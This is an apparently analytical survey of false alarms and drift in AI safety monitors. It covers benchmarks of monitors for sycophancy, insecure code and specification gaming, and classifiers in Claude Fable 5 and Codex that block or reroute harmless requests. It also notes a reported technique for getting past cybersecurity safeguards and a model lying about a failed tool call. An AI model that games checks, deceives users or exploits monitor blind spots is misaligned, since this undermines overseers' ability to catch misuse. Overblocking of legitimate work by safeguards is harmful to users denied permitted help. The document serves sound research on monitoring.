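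The gap is larger still between chat and the work of agents. In *UniGuard* (2026), Llama Guard and two versions of Qwen3Guard had F1 scores between 7.3 and 9.8 out of 100 on ATBench, a benchmark of agent trajectories. AgentDoG-4B, a guard model for such trajectories, scored 71.1. If half the test items were harmful, a guard model with an F1 of 10 could have caught at most about a tenth of them, no matter how many harmless ones it flagged.

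### AutoMonitor-Bench: training on one kind of misbehaviour

Yang and colleagues tested how a monitor trained on one kind of misbehaviour performs on another. Their benchmark, published in January 2026, pairs every misbehaving response with a harmless one on the same task, so a monitor can't succeed by recognising the topic.

The benchmark covers three kinds of misbehaviour. The first is safety and permission violations, which include harmful answers and insecure code. Yang and colleagues paired the insecure code with secure code for the same job. The second is sycophancy. They added a cue to a question, such as a user's claim to be certain of a wrong answer, and kept only the cases where a model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the wrong answer with it. The third is specification gaming, which means exploiting a loophole in a measure of success. For this, they added temptations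 to ordinary tasks, such as a remark that an automated reviewer reads the author's notes, and labelled a response benign if it still did the task properly.

Those honest responses to tempting tasks caused many false alarms. Yang and colleagues give detailed figures for four monitors, which flagged 47% to 65% of these responses when asked for a simple yes or no. The same monitors flagged 14% to 25% of the harmless counterparts of the sycophancy cases. The monitors may have been reacting to the suspicious text in the task, even though the response ignored it.

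Asking monitors to quote their evidence raised the overall false-positive rate for three of the four monitors. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 36% to 58%, while its miss rate fell from 15% to 7%. Yang and colleagues think that requiring quotations leads monitors to over-interpret passages that are easy to quote. Putting a few labelled examples in the prompt had mixed effects. GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate rose from 32% to 48%, while its miss rate fell from 36% to 18%. Qwen3-14B's false-positive rate fell from 39% to 29% with no change in misses, so a small reference set can help. All four are inexpensive models from 2025 or earlier, and today's best models might do considerably better.

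In the training experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on one kind of misbehaviour at a time and tested them on all three kinds. The table gives some results for the larger model, Qwen3-8B, with the miss rate first and the false-positive rate second.

| Training data | Tested on insecure code | Tested on sycophantic answers | Tested on gaming in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 15% / 40% | 60% / 5% | 43% / 47% |
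| Insecure code | 0.3% / 3% | 71% / 9% | 90% / 1% |
| Sycophantic answers | 6% / 76% | 16% / 18% | 15% / 79% |

Training on insecure code made the monitor almost perfect at recognising insecure code, but on gaming in code it missed 90% of cases and raised hardly any false alarms. Training on sycophantic answers produced a monitor that caught most misbehaviour of every kind but flagged more than three quarters of the harmless code. Its extra training had consisted of questions and answers, so it had seen no examples of harmless code.

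A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, showed the same pattern, with false-positive rates of 64% to 93% after training on sycophantic answers. Training on the full set of 153,581 examples lowered false alarms overall, but the model then missed 70% of the gaming in code, compared with 49% before any training. Yang and colleagues describe gaming as unseen in this experiment, so even a large training set did not prepare the monitor for a kind of misbehaviour it did not include.

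The experiment is good evidence that narrow training can cause both severe false alarms and severe misses, but it doesn't establish how large either effect is in deployed systems. Yang and colleagues used one training method on two small models, and wrote many of the temptations themselves. They also dropped the strict pairing of harmful and harmless responses when they built the training set, which may have removed many of the hard negatives that make the benchmark difficult.

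### Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is an example of how such errors look to users, although its developer, Anthropic, knowingly accepted many of them. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the system told the user. Anthropic warned that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests, but said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

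Complaints began almost immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking the model "What is protein?" the day after the launch and being sent to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz said standard cancer terminology had triggered the safeguards. Some observers guessed that the system also considered a user's earlier conversations and profile, but Anthropic did not confirm this.

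These reports don't contradict the 5% figure, because it averages over all sessions. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and every one triggered a fallback, biology would add only three percentage points to the average. A biologist could then be unable to use the model for her work while more than 95% of all sessions ran without interruption. The figure also isn't a false-positive rate, because some flagged sessions may have involved real attempts at misuse, and a session with ten flags counts the same as a session with one. It is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm. We can't calculate a rate from the anecdotes either, because nobody knows how many harmless questions about proteins or cancer went through.

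The classifier that flagged "What is protein?" may have been applying a broad rule correctly, because Anthropic had arranged for most requests about biology and chemistry to go to Opus 4.8. A classifier that had learned biological vocabulary but seen too few harmless biology questions could also have flagged it. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. It widened the block because it was no longer sure that this was enough for a more capable model, and it preferred releasing Fable 5 with overly broad safeguards to delaying it.

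The cybersecurity classifier described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is a more suggestive case. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

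One would expect this if developers added examples of a new attack that looks much like everyday work. A request to find a flaw in code is much the same whether the user wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. But Anthropic had also made its safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and a wide margin produces false alarms even if the training data cover harmless work well. In the same period, Anthropic was adjusting its safeguards against requests to help develop competing AI models. It had originally hidden the effects of these safeguards from users. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might experience more false positives while the company refined those classifiers.

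The biology classifier improved in August, when Anthropic retrained it on the rewritten rules. These describe harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company had commented on them. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the mix of requests was the same before and after, and the new classifier still catches everything Anthropic wants to block, then about 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks were for content the company no longer thought worth blocking. But Anthropic says only that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content (work that could serve good or bad ends). It published no miss rate, so some of the 85 may have been dangerous requests that now get through.

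Better coverage of harmless biology probably contributed to the improvement. But Anthropic also moved the boundary between allowed and blocked content, which would have reduced fallbacks on its own. The training data are not public, so outsiders can't separate the two effects. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users had seen sessions stop mid-task.

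By October, the classifiers still sent a large fraction of requests in virology, toxicology and drug design to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users to expect this often even for routine cybersecurity tasks. It also says that, as of September 2026, false-positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and AI development, but gives no numbers. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests in these three categories that the classifiers block before any answer appears, so a user may have to pay for a harmless biology question that was blocked.

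*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Fable 5 assesses each conversation after it has answered. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful. The monitor helps Anthropic find misuse and decide what people should review. It is separate from the blocking classifiers, so its 1% false-positive rate doesn't indicate how often they interrupt harmless work.

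### OpenAI's rerouting of cybersecurity requests

OpenAI had introduced a similar arrangement in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers check for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic", and admitted that the classifiers might occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

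OpenAI gave no figure for the share of traffic or the false-positive rate, which, as with Fable 5, are different measures. Errors are likely because defensive work often relies on the same knowledge as an attack. OpenAI names penetration testing, vulnerability research and malware analysis as examples. A classifier whose harmless examples came mainly from ordinary programmers would probably flag specialists in these fields. OpenAI has not published its training data, so this too is only an inference.

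The share of traffic affected could understate the effect on individual developers, because OpenAI at first applied most checks to whole accounts. Developers whose accounts were restricted could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity. If the system wrongly restricted one account in 1,000, and all accounts were equally active, only 0.1% of traffic would go to the weaker model, but that would include all of the affected developers' traffic. OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, which would limit the damage from a single mistake.

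Some of those developers may not have known about the rerouting. When OpenAI wrote its explanation, only a test version of the Codex command-line program displayed a notice when rerouting occurred, and other versions were due to do so within days. Without the notice, developers would have had to check the request logs to see which model had answered, and those who didn't might have noticed only that the answers were worse. OpenAI asked users to report mistaken rerouting through a feedback command, but users who didn't notice it couldn't report it, so complaints from those first days would undercount the false alarms.

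## Reference sets that have gone out of date

A reference set that covers harmless behaviour well at first can become outdated as the agent, its tools or the company using it changes. The classifier then compares new behaviour with an old record. A difference between the data used to build a classifier and the data it processes in use is called distribution shift, or drift when it develops over time.

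### Three kinds of shift

Let x be everything the monitor reads about an action, and let y be the correct label, which is 1 if the action is harmful or unauthorised and 0 if it is benign. The probability of meeting a particular pair can be written in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. Agents do different things, but the correct label for any given action stays the same. In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. The base rate of harm rises or falls, but harmful actions and benign actions each look the same as before. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the correct label for the same action in the same context is now different.

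In the same notation, the false-positive rate at a threshold t is

f = P(score(x) > t | y = 0)

The false-alarm rate f depends only on the classifier and on what benign actions look like. Label shift changes neither, so it can't change f, though it can change precision a lot. Suppose a monitor checks a million actions, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 80% of the harmful actions and flags 0.5% of the benign ones. The table shows what happens if the classifier stays the same and one other condition changes.

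| Change | True alarms | False alarms | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 4,995 | 0.50% | 13.8% |
| Only 100 actions are harmful | 80 | about 5,000 | 0.50% | 1.6% |
| 5% of benign actions are of a new kind, and the monitor flags a fifth of those | 800 | about 14,735 | 1.48% | 5.1% |
| A new policy permits 500 of the actions it used to forbid | 400 | 5,395 | 0.54% | 6.9% |

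The second row could describe a company that switches to a better-behaved model. The monitor treats benign actions exactly as it did before, but nearly every alarm is now false, so someone reading the alarms might conclude that the monitor had broken.

In the third row, the false-positive rate itself rises. If a share q of benign actions is of a new kind, and the monitor flags those actions at a rate g, the overall rate becomes (1 − q)f + qg. A new tool may go unnoticed while agents use it for one action in a hundred, but when they use it for one in five, the same g adds twenty times as much to the overall rate.

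The fourth row assumes that the monitor flagged 80% of the 500 newly permitted actions, as it did of the rest. The flags are the same as in the first row, but 400 that used to be correct are now false alarms. Agents will probably also take an action more often once it is allowed. If the 500 actions became 10,000, the monitor would raise 8,000 false alarms. If the policy became stricter instead, actions that the monitor had rightly let through would become misses.

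Label shift also makes it misleading to read the classifier's score as a probability. If a developer trained the classifier on equal numbers of harmful and benign examples, but only one action in 1,000 is harmful in use, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.9% that the action is harmful.

### What ages a monitor

A new model is the most obvious cause and can bring all three shifts at once. It may misbehave less often than the old one. It may also work differently, for example by writing one long script where the old model ran ten short commands. If the long scripts in the reference set came mostly from attacks, the monitor may flag the new model's ordinary work. Users who trust the new model more may also give it wider authority, which changes the correct label for some of its actions.

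Probes depend even more closely on a particular model, because they read its activations. A new model has different activations, so the old probe's weights don't apply to it and the developer has to train another. A small update to the same model is more likely to cause trouble unnoticed, because the old probe still runs and still roughly works. Suppose the scores of benign actions follow a bell curve and the developer has set the threshold 2.58 standard deviations above the average, where it flags 0.5% of them. If the update raises the average benign score by half a standard deviation, the false-positive rate rises to 1.9%, and if it raises the average by a full standard deviation, the rate rises to almost 6%. With any classifier that scores actions this way, a small shift in the scores has a larger proportional effect when the threshold is stricter.

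New tools can make a sensible rule too broad. Someone who wrote a rule against sending company data to outside services may have been thinking of upload commands. Once the agent has a web search tool, the rule also covers a search for the name of an unreleased product, which might be a real leak or an ordinary check that nobody else uses the name. A trained classifier has a different problem because it has no examples of the tool, harmful or harmless.

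Longer tasks can outgrow the limits that developers set for shorter ones. In April 2026, OpenAI released an automatic reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer as a separate agent that approves or denies actions that cross the boundary of the sandbox (the restricted environment Codex works in), so that a person doesn't have to. The reviewer reads a size-limited record of the conversation. In *codex-rs*, part of the program's source code, Owen Lin explains that when the user's messages alone exceeded the limit, the software used to replace the whole record with a short placeholder. The reviewer could then lose the recent tool call and result that explained the action under review, especially when the agent requested network access. Lin's fix keeps a shortened record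 instead. He doesn't say whether the missing context led to wrong denials or wrong approvals, and it could have led to either.

A threshold that suited short tasks can also be too low for longer ones. If errors are independent and 5% of harmless 50-step tasks cross the threshold at least once, about 40% of harmless 500-step tasks will.

Written reference sets like auto mode's are easier to update than other kinds when policy changes. If Anthropic had instead trained a classifier on thousands of old verdicts, it would have had to relabel every blocked push to a main branch once the rule changed. OpenAI advises people who write rules for its automated code reviewer to describe outcomes, not function names that may change, and to narrow or remove guidance that keeps producing noise. That reviewer looks for faults in code, not misbehaving agents, but a safety rule that depends on a particular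 name will go out of date just as easily.

### A company moves its code

Suppose a monitor checks 40,000 benign actions a day by a company's coding agents, and 2,000 of these are pushes to the company's code host. The monitor has a list of trusted destinations and treats source code sent anywhere else as a possible leak. Similarly, Codex's reviewer blocks sending private data to untrusted destinations, according to OpenAI. Auto mode also has a list of trusted infrastructure. Now suppose the company moves all its repositories to a new host over a weekend, and nobody tells the team that maintains the monitor's list.

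On Monday every push sends private code to a new server that isn't on the list. If the monitor flagged 0.4% of benign actions before the move, it raised 160 false alarms a day. It now raises 2,152 a day, or 5.4% of benign actions, and 93% of the alarms are for pushes to the new server.

This looks like covariate shift because the address is new to the monitor, but the correct label has changed too. A week earlier, a push to the same address would have sent the company's code to an unapproved server, and a flag would have been right. A broader reference set could have filled other gaps, but not this one, because a larger record of last year's pushes would only have added more examples of the old host.

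The monitor can't easily verify that the company has moved to the new host. Codex's reviewer can make read-only checks to gather missing context, though OpenAI says it does so rarely. A check might show that the repository's settings name the new host, or a message in the conversation might announce the move, but an attacker could have changed the settings or written the message. So someone with the authority to approve a destination has to update the list.

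Until then, the effect on the work depends on how the system handles a denial. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reason and tells it not to seek the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise has to stop and ask the user. There is no safer way to push to the company's only code host, so an agent that follows the instruction will stop and ask. Codex also interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, but one blocked push among many approved actions won't reach either limit. The company therefore sees hundreds of small interruptions spread over many sessions, and each developer may think she is the only one affected.

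Besides causing false alarms at the new host, the outdated list can cause misses at the old one. If the company gives up its old address and a stranger registers it, the monitor will still allow agents to send code there.

Auto mode would avoid part of this problem, because a developer whose repository already points to the new host could probably keep pushing to it. But if she had listed the company's other repositories under the old address, the classifier would block pushes to their new locations.

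### Measuring decay in malware detection

Malware researchers have a good method for measuring how quickly a classifier goes out of date. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, asked whether Android malware detection was a solved problem, since some published classifiers had F1 scores as high as 0.99. They argued that two experimental faults commonly inflated such results, built a testing framework that removes both, and used it to evaluate three published classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

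Pendlebury and colleagues call the first fault temporal bias. Suppose a researcher shuffles three years of apps, trains a classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. The classifier then learns from third-year apps before judging first-year ones, which couldn't happen in real use. If a new family of malware appears in the third year, some of its members will be in the training data and others in the test, so the test won't show how well the classifier detects a family it hasn't seen. In a time-ordered test, the researcher trains the classifier only on apps from before a certain date, then measures its performance on apps from each later month without retraining it. Pendlebury and colleagues summarise the resulting curve as an "area under time", which is in effect the average score over the test period.

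A subtler mistake is to take the benign examples from one period and the malicious ones from another. The classifier can then separate them by signs of their age, such as an obsolete system function, and appear to recognise malware.

The second fault, spatial bias, is a ratio of harmful to harmless items that differs from the one the classifier will meet in use. This alone can greatly change an F1 score, even when the classifier's error rates stay the same. For example, a classifier that catches 90% of malware and flags 2% of harmless apps has an F1 of 0.94 if 50% of the apps are malware, 0.87 if 10% are, and 0.46 if 1% are.

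Classifiers tend to perform much worse in time-ordered tests. In studies of Windows malware, classifiers trained on samples from one period did well on samples from soon afterwards but deteriorated quickly on samples from months or years later, even with plenty of training data. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the Android study, reports that classifiers may not stay consistent over time even with retraining. Its framework can also test performance over a chosen period, such as the next three months, which helps in deciding how often to retrain.

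The method applies to monitors of AI systems better than any particular rate of decay does. Malware writers change their programs partly to escape detection, so the harmful class keeps changing. False alarms on AI agents depend on changes in the harmless class, some of which happen suddenly, on the day a company installs a new model or tool. F1 is also the wrong measure here, because it can fall without any rise in the false-positive rate.

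A better test for an AI monitor would track its false-positive rate directly. The developer would set the threshold on benign actions from January to March, freeze the monitor, and then measure the rate for each later month and each new version of the agent. To isolate the effect of a new model, she could give the old and new models the same harmless tasks and run the frozen monitor on both. Splitting the year's actions at random would not work, because it would put examples of the new model's work in the training data.

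Labels can be wrong even in a test like this. New malware samples may wait days or even years for a settled label. With agents, a developer may report a false alarm within minutes of a blocked push, while a quiet leak may take months to discover. The latest month of data will then contain some harmful actions labelled benign. If the monitor flagged those leaks, the correct flags will count as false alarms, and the estimated false-positive rate will be slightly too high. Retraining on the same labels will also teach the monitor to let similar leaks through.

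### Errors that come from updating

Frequently retraining a classifier to keep up with drift can introduce new errors. After the company's move, the monitor logs 2,000 blocked pushes a day. A blocked push never runs, so the log doesn't show that it would have been harmless. If the developer uses the monitor's past flags as labels for the next version, the new classifier will learn from thousands of examples that pushes to the new host are leaks.

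Discarding old data can also cause false alarms. Many systems retrain on a moving window of recent examples to exclude outdated behaviour. With a 90-day window, a classifier retrained in November has no examples of the jobs that the accounts department runs only at the end of December, even though last year's classifier may have recognised them.

Prompted monitors don't need retraining, but a new prompt can make them worse, as happened with Codex's reviewer in July 2026. On 13 July, OpenAI released version 0.144.2 of the Codex command-line program. According to the release note, quoted in the blog article *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, this version restored the reviewer's previous policy, request format and tool behaviour after "rolling back a prompting regression" (a regression is a change that makes software work worse).

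The note doesn't describe the fault. It mentions neither false alarms nor misses, so it doesn't support the article's more detailed claims about which harmless actions the reviewer blocked. It also doesn't give the fault's duration, but Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) dates the stable release of version 0.144.0 to 9 July. If the faulty prompt arrived with that version, users had it for about four days.

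Still, the list of what OpenAI restored shows that the written policy is only one of the things that can affect a prompted monitor's verdicts. The layout of the request also matters, because it determines which evidence the model receives and in what order. So does the reviewer's use of tools, which it may need to find missing context. An engineer who changes either of these could change the verdict on an ordinary push without editing any rule.

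Comparing average rates before and after an update may not reveal such changes. If the old and new prompts each flag 40 of the same 10,000 benign actions, both have a false-positive rate of 0.4%, but they may have flagged entirely different actions. In that case, 80 verdicts have changed, and 40 actions that used to run are now blocked. Developers can find these cases by running both versions on the same recorded actions and reading every disagreement. The recording has to be recent, because if it ended before the company moved its code, both versions would approve every push in it, and the developers would not see that the list of trusted destinations was out of date.

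## Unfamiliar actions and harmful actions

When an agent gets a new tool or a company moves its code, a novelty detector may flag harmless actions only because they are missing from its record of normal behaviour. Whether that is a good reason to stop an action depends on how strongly unfamiliarity correlates with harm.

### How a detector measures unfamiliarity

Developers build novelty detectors by one-class classification, training them only on normal examples. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes the task in LLM safety as scoring how typical a new input is of safe data, without using any unsafe data. Many methods base this score on the input's distance from the normal examples.

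Ordinary distance works badly when some measurements vary more than others, or when they rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of measurements for one item, and μ is their average over the normal examples. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together.

Suppose a company's coding agents edit 10 files per task on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and run 30 commands, with a standard deviation of 10. Tasks with more edits usually need more commands, and the correlation is 0.8. If z₁ and z₂ are the two measurements expressed in standard deviations from their averages, the formula becomes

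D² = (z₁² − 1.6 z₁z₂ + z₂²) / 0.36

A task with 18 edits and 50 commands is two standard deviations above average on both, and its distance is 2.1. A task with 18 edits and only 10 commands is as far from average on each measurement, but its distance is 6.3 because the combination is so rare. If normal tasks follow a bell curve, a threshold of 3.03 flags 1% of them. A detector with that threshold would pass the first task and flag the second, even though the agent in the second task may have written one script that made all 18 edits.

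Researchers often apply the same formula to a model's activations. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how activations change from one layer to the next. It ignores correlations between these measurements and divides each one's deviation by its standard deviation, so a small deviation counts heavily when the measurement hardly varies across normal inputs. Activations may not follow a bell curve, though. Müller and Hein (2025) found severe departures from one in image models in *Mahalanobis++*, so setting the threshold from held-out normal examples is safer than setting it from theory.

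A detector can also measure how improbable an item is. A language model trained on normal conversations assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), and the detector combines the n probabilities into a perplexity:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ)]

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, so a few very unlikely ones may barely raise it. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If five of them have a probability of 0.001 instead, it rises only to 2.3, although five tokens may be enough to name a stranger's server. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports this dilution in conversations where an assistant lied about a failed function call.

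### From unusual to suspicious

Treating an unfamiliar action as probably harmful assumes that the record covers nearly all harmless behaviour, that the detector measures something related to harm, that harmful actions differ more from the record than harmless ones do, and that this difference is large enough to outweigh the rarity of harmful actions.

A small record of harmless behaviour rarely covers all of it, even if nothing has changed since the developer collected it. Suppose a detector records the lowest and highest value of each measurement in 20 normal runs and flags anything outside those ranges. The next normal run has a 2 in 21 chance (9.5%) of setting a new extreme on any one measurement. With ten independent measurements, 63% of normal runs would set off an alarm. With 200 reference runs instead of 20, about 10% would. Adding measurements raises the false alarm rate. Cao, Deng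 and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, told OpenAI's Codex agent to write arcade-game monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number. The monitors missed no failures, but they raised an alarm in 99.8% of normal games.

A detector can also respond to a difference unrelated to harm. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. They fitted detectors to the activations for easy Alice questions and tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob cases. When they replaced the two names with many, detection got worse or failed to improve on all but one of the tasks they compared, which suggests that the detectors had partly been responding to an unfamiliar name.

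A detector's measurements may leave out the detail that distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examined a detector that looks for agents recalling something from memory and then sending it. An agent that leaks a secret does this, but so does one that looks up a deadline and emails it to the team. The two differ only in the recipient's address, which the detector doesn't use. Its false-positive rate therefore depended largely on whether the model routinely consulted its memory before writing.

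Harmful items may even be closer to the normal examples than harmless ones are. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, fitted a distance score to non-hateful tweets and tested it with the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5, and the distance score got 0.444, while a classifier trained on labelled examples got 0.644 from the same measurements. The reason is that

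average squared distance = (distance of the group's centre)² + (spread of the group)²

Suppose harmless texts have their centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 3, while hateful texts have their centre at 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The average squared distance from 0 is 9 for the harmless texts and 5 for the hateful ones. A threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless texts would catch practically none of the hateful ones. Saghir's score did rank spam and jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) in the right direction, so this reversal does not always happen, but it is a risk to test for.

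Even if harmful actions are usually more unusual, they may be too rare for a flag to mean much. The odds form of Bayes' rule separates the two considerations:

P(harmful | flag) / P(benign | flag) = [P(flag | harmful) / P(flag | benign)] × [P(harmful) / P(benign)]

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the detector flags half of the harmful actions and 1% of the benign ones. A harmful action is then 50 times as likely to be flagged as a benign one, so a flag raises the odds of harm from 1:9,999 to 50:9,999, a probability of about 0.5%. If a model upgrade makes 10% of benign actions unfamiliar enough to be flagged, a harmful action is only 5 times as likely to be flagged, and the probability that a flagged action is harmful falls to 0.05%, even though the harmful actions haven't changed. Flags would be right more often than wrong only if the detector flagged no more than one benign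 action in 20,000.

Further evidence can raise the odds. If a second, independent check is 160 times as likely to flag a harmful action as a benign one, an action that sets off both checks before the upgrade has a 44% chance of being harmful. But the checks are often not independent. According to *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), false alarms in live systems seldom happen by chance, and the usual cause is honest work that looks like an attack. An engineer repairing an outage may use emergency access and run commands directly on live systems. Both actions are rare and look like an intrusion, so one harmless incident can set off every check at once.

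### The semantic gap

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a related argument about computer networks in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They wanted to explain why operators used so few of the many anomaly detectors that researchers had published for network intrusions. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding meaningful exceptions. A spam filter learns from plenty of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has only ordinary traffic to learn from. That traffic is so varied that strange but harmless events occur all the time.

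Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the distance between a report that something is abnormal and an explanation of what it means to the operator. The explanation is difficult partly because it depends on local policy, since one site may forbid file sharing that another allows. They recommended giving a machine-learning detector a narrow task and a clearly described threat, and working out what its measurements mean, rather than abandoning machine learning for security.

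Cao and colleagues measured a similar gap in programs that AI agents had written to play games and run a simulated online service. Their monitor learned the usual ranges of general statistics from 20 normal runs of each program. They then changed the environment and counted a program as failing if its score fell below half its normal level. They compared the monitor with a rule that raised an alarm when a run had fewer than half the usual number of successes. In the table, a false alarm is an alarm about a program that still worked after the change.

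| Task | Novelty monitor: failures missed | Novelty monitor: false alarms | Outcome rule: failures missed | Outcome rule: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 5% | 69% | 7% | 11% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 18% | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| Online service | 0% | 52% | 8% | 0% |

In unchanged environments, the novelty monitor raised false alarms in at most 3% of runs, so it would have looked excellent in a test under familiar conditions. The comparison somewhat favours the outcome rule, which defines failure almost as the researchers did. Their definition counted a program that had lost 40% of its score as working, so some of the "false" alarms indicated real damage. Still, the monitor mostly detected change, and the narrow outcome rule was much better at detecting failure in these tasks.

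Language models may help distinguish harmful actions from unfamiliar ones, because they can interpret a record as well as measure it. Given unlabelled records from Seaquest, Codex judged the program to be failing in 94% of the games where it was failing, and in only 9% of the games with harmless changes. But those records showed how the game was going, while the record of a push to an unfamiliar server may not show who owns the server.

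### What novelty detection can add

The best argument for novelty detection is that nobody can list every harm in advance. Yang and colleagues found that a monitor trained on one kind of misbehaviour can miss most cases of another.

Feng and colleagues tested this argument. They trained guard models on a deliberately narrow set of conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of that set, including scheming, extreme flattery and deception about tool use. They then added a novelty score to the guard model's score. To see how the combined score treated harmless but unfamiliar conversations, they also translated ordinary conversations into Swahili. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations.

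| Monitor | Harmful conversations caught (average) | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance and 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |
| With a language model's estimate of its own uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |

These averages include one test set of familiar harm. For the seven unseen kinds alone, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the average detection rate from 31% to 38%. The gain was largest for jailbreaks, from 46% to 65%, while detection of insecure code rose only from zero to 1.8%. This is a modest improvement for a monitor that also flags nearly every conversation in an unfamiliar language. Adding 20 harmless examples removed most of those false alarms without reducing the average detection rate. This may have been easy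 because the Swahili conversations all differed from the training data in the same way. A developer can also make this repair only after noticing what is missing.

Experiments on agents also suggest that novelty is useful but weak evidence. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, monitored customer-service agents that could fail without any error message. They recorded the activations just before each action, measured their distance from those in 64 successful runs, and scored each run by its most distant step. The AUROC was 0.787, far better than that of a language model asked whether the run had succeeded, which called 99% of runs failures. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the detector's precision would be 25% if one run in 20 failed and 6% if one in 100 did. In most of the failures the agent gave up, so the results are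 little evidence about deliberate harm.

Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for people to review, and the odds calculation supports them. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads actions at random will read about 10,000 for each harmful one she finds. If she reads only flagged actions, she will read about 200 in the earlier example, and still only about 2,000 after the upgrade. A detector whose flags are almost all false can therefore save reviewers a lot of reading, provided that a flag doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

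Anomaly detectors can also be faster than language models acting as judges. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes a small detector for agents that takes 32 milliseconds, compared with more than half a second for a language-model judge. The paper reports F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic benchmarks, but these scores don't measure the detector's false-positive rate on real work.

### A third verdict

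A classifier with only two verdicts must label every input harmful or harmless, even one that resembles neither group of training examples. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) adds a third verdict, "out-of-distribution", for such inputs. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from the input to the centre of the safe examples and to the centre of the unsafe ones, and gives the third verdict if both distances exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 4, an input at a distance of 2 from the safe centre and 6 from the unsafe centre is familiar and close to the safe examples. An input at distances of 8 and 9 is also closer to the safe examples, but it is too far from both groups for that to be good evidence that it is harmless.

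The system's response to an action matters more than the label it assigns. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* describes a system that abstains when its score passes the threshold. If that leaves a harmless request unanswered, it is still a false positive. A developer could lower her published false-positive rate by relabelling harmless actions from "harmful" to "unfamiliar" while still blocking them. She should therefore publish how many harmless actions get each label and what happens to them.

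If an unfamiliar action has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, blocking every unfamiliar action does less expected damage only if a harmful action is at least 200 times as bad as a needless block. After the model upgrade, it would have to be 2,000 times as bad. Deleting a production database might meet that standard, but reading a project file would not. It therefore seems best to allow and log unfamiliar actions that are easy to undo, and to ask the user before running the others. Always allowing unfamiliar actions would be risky, because an attacker could make an attack look like nothing in the training data.

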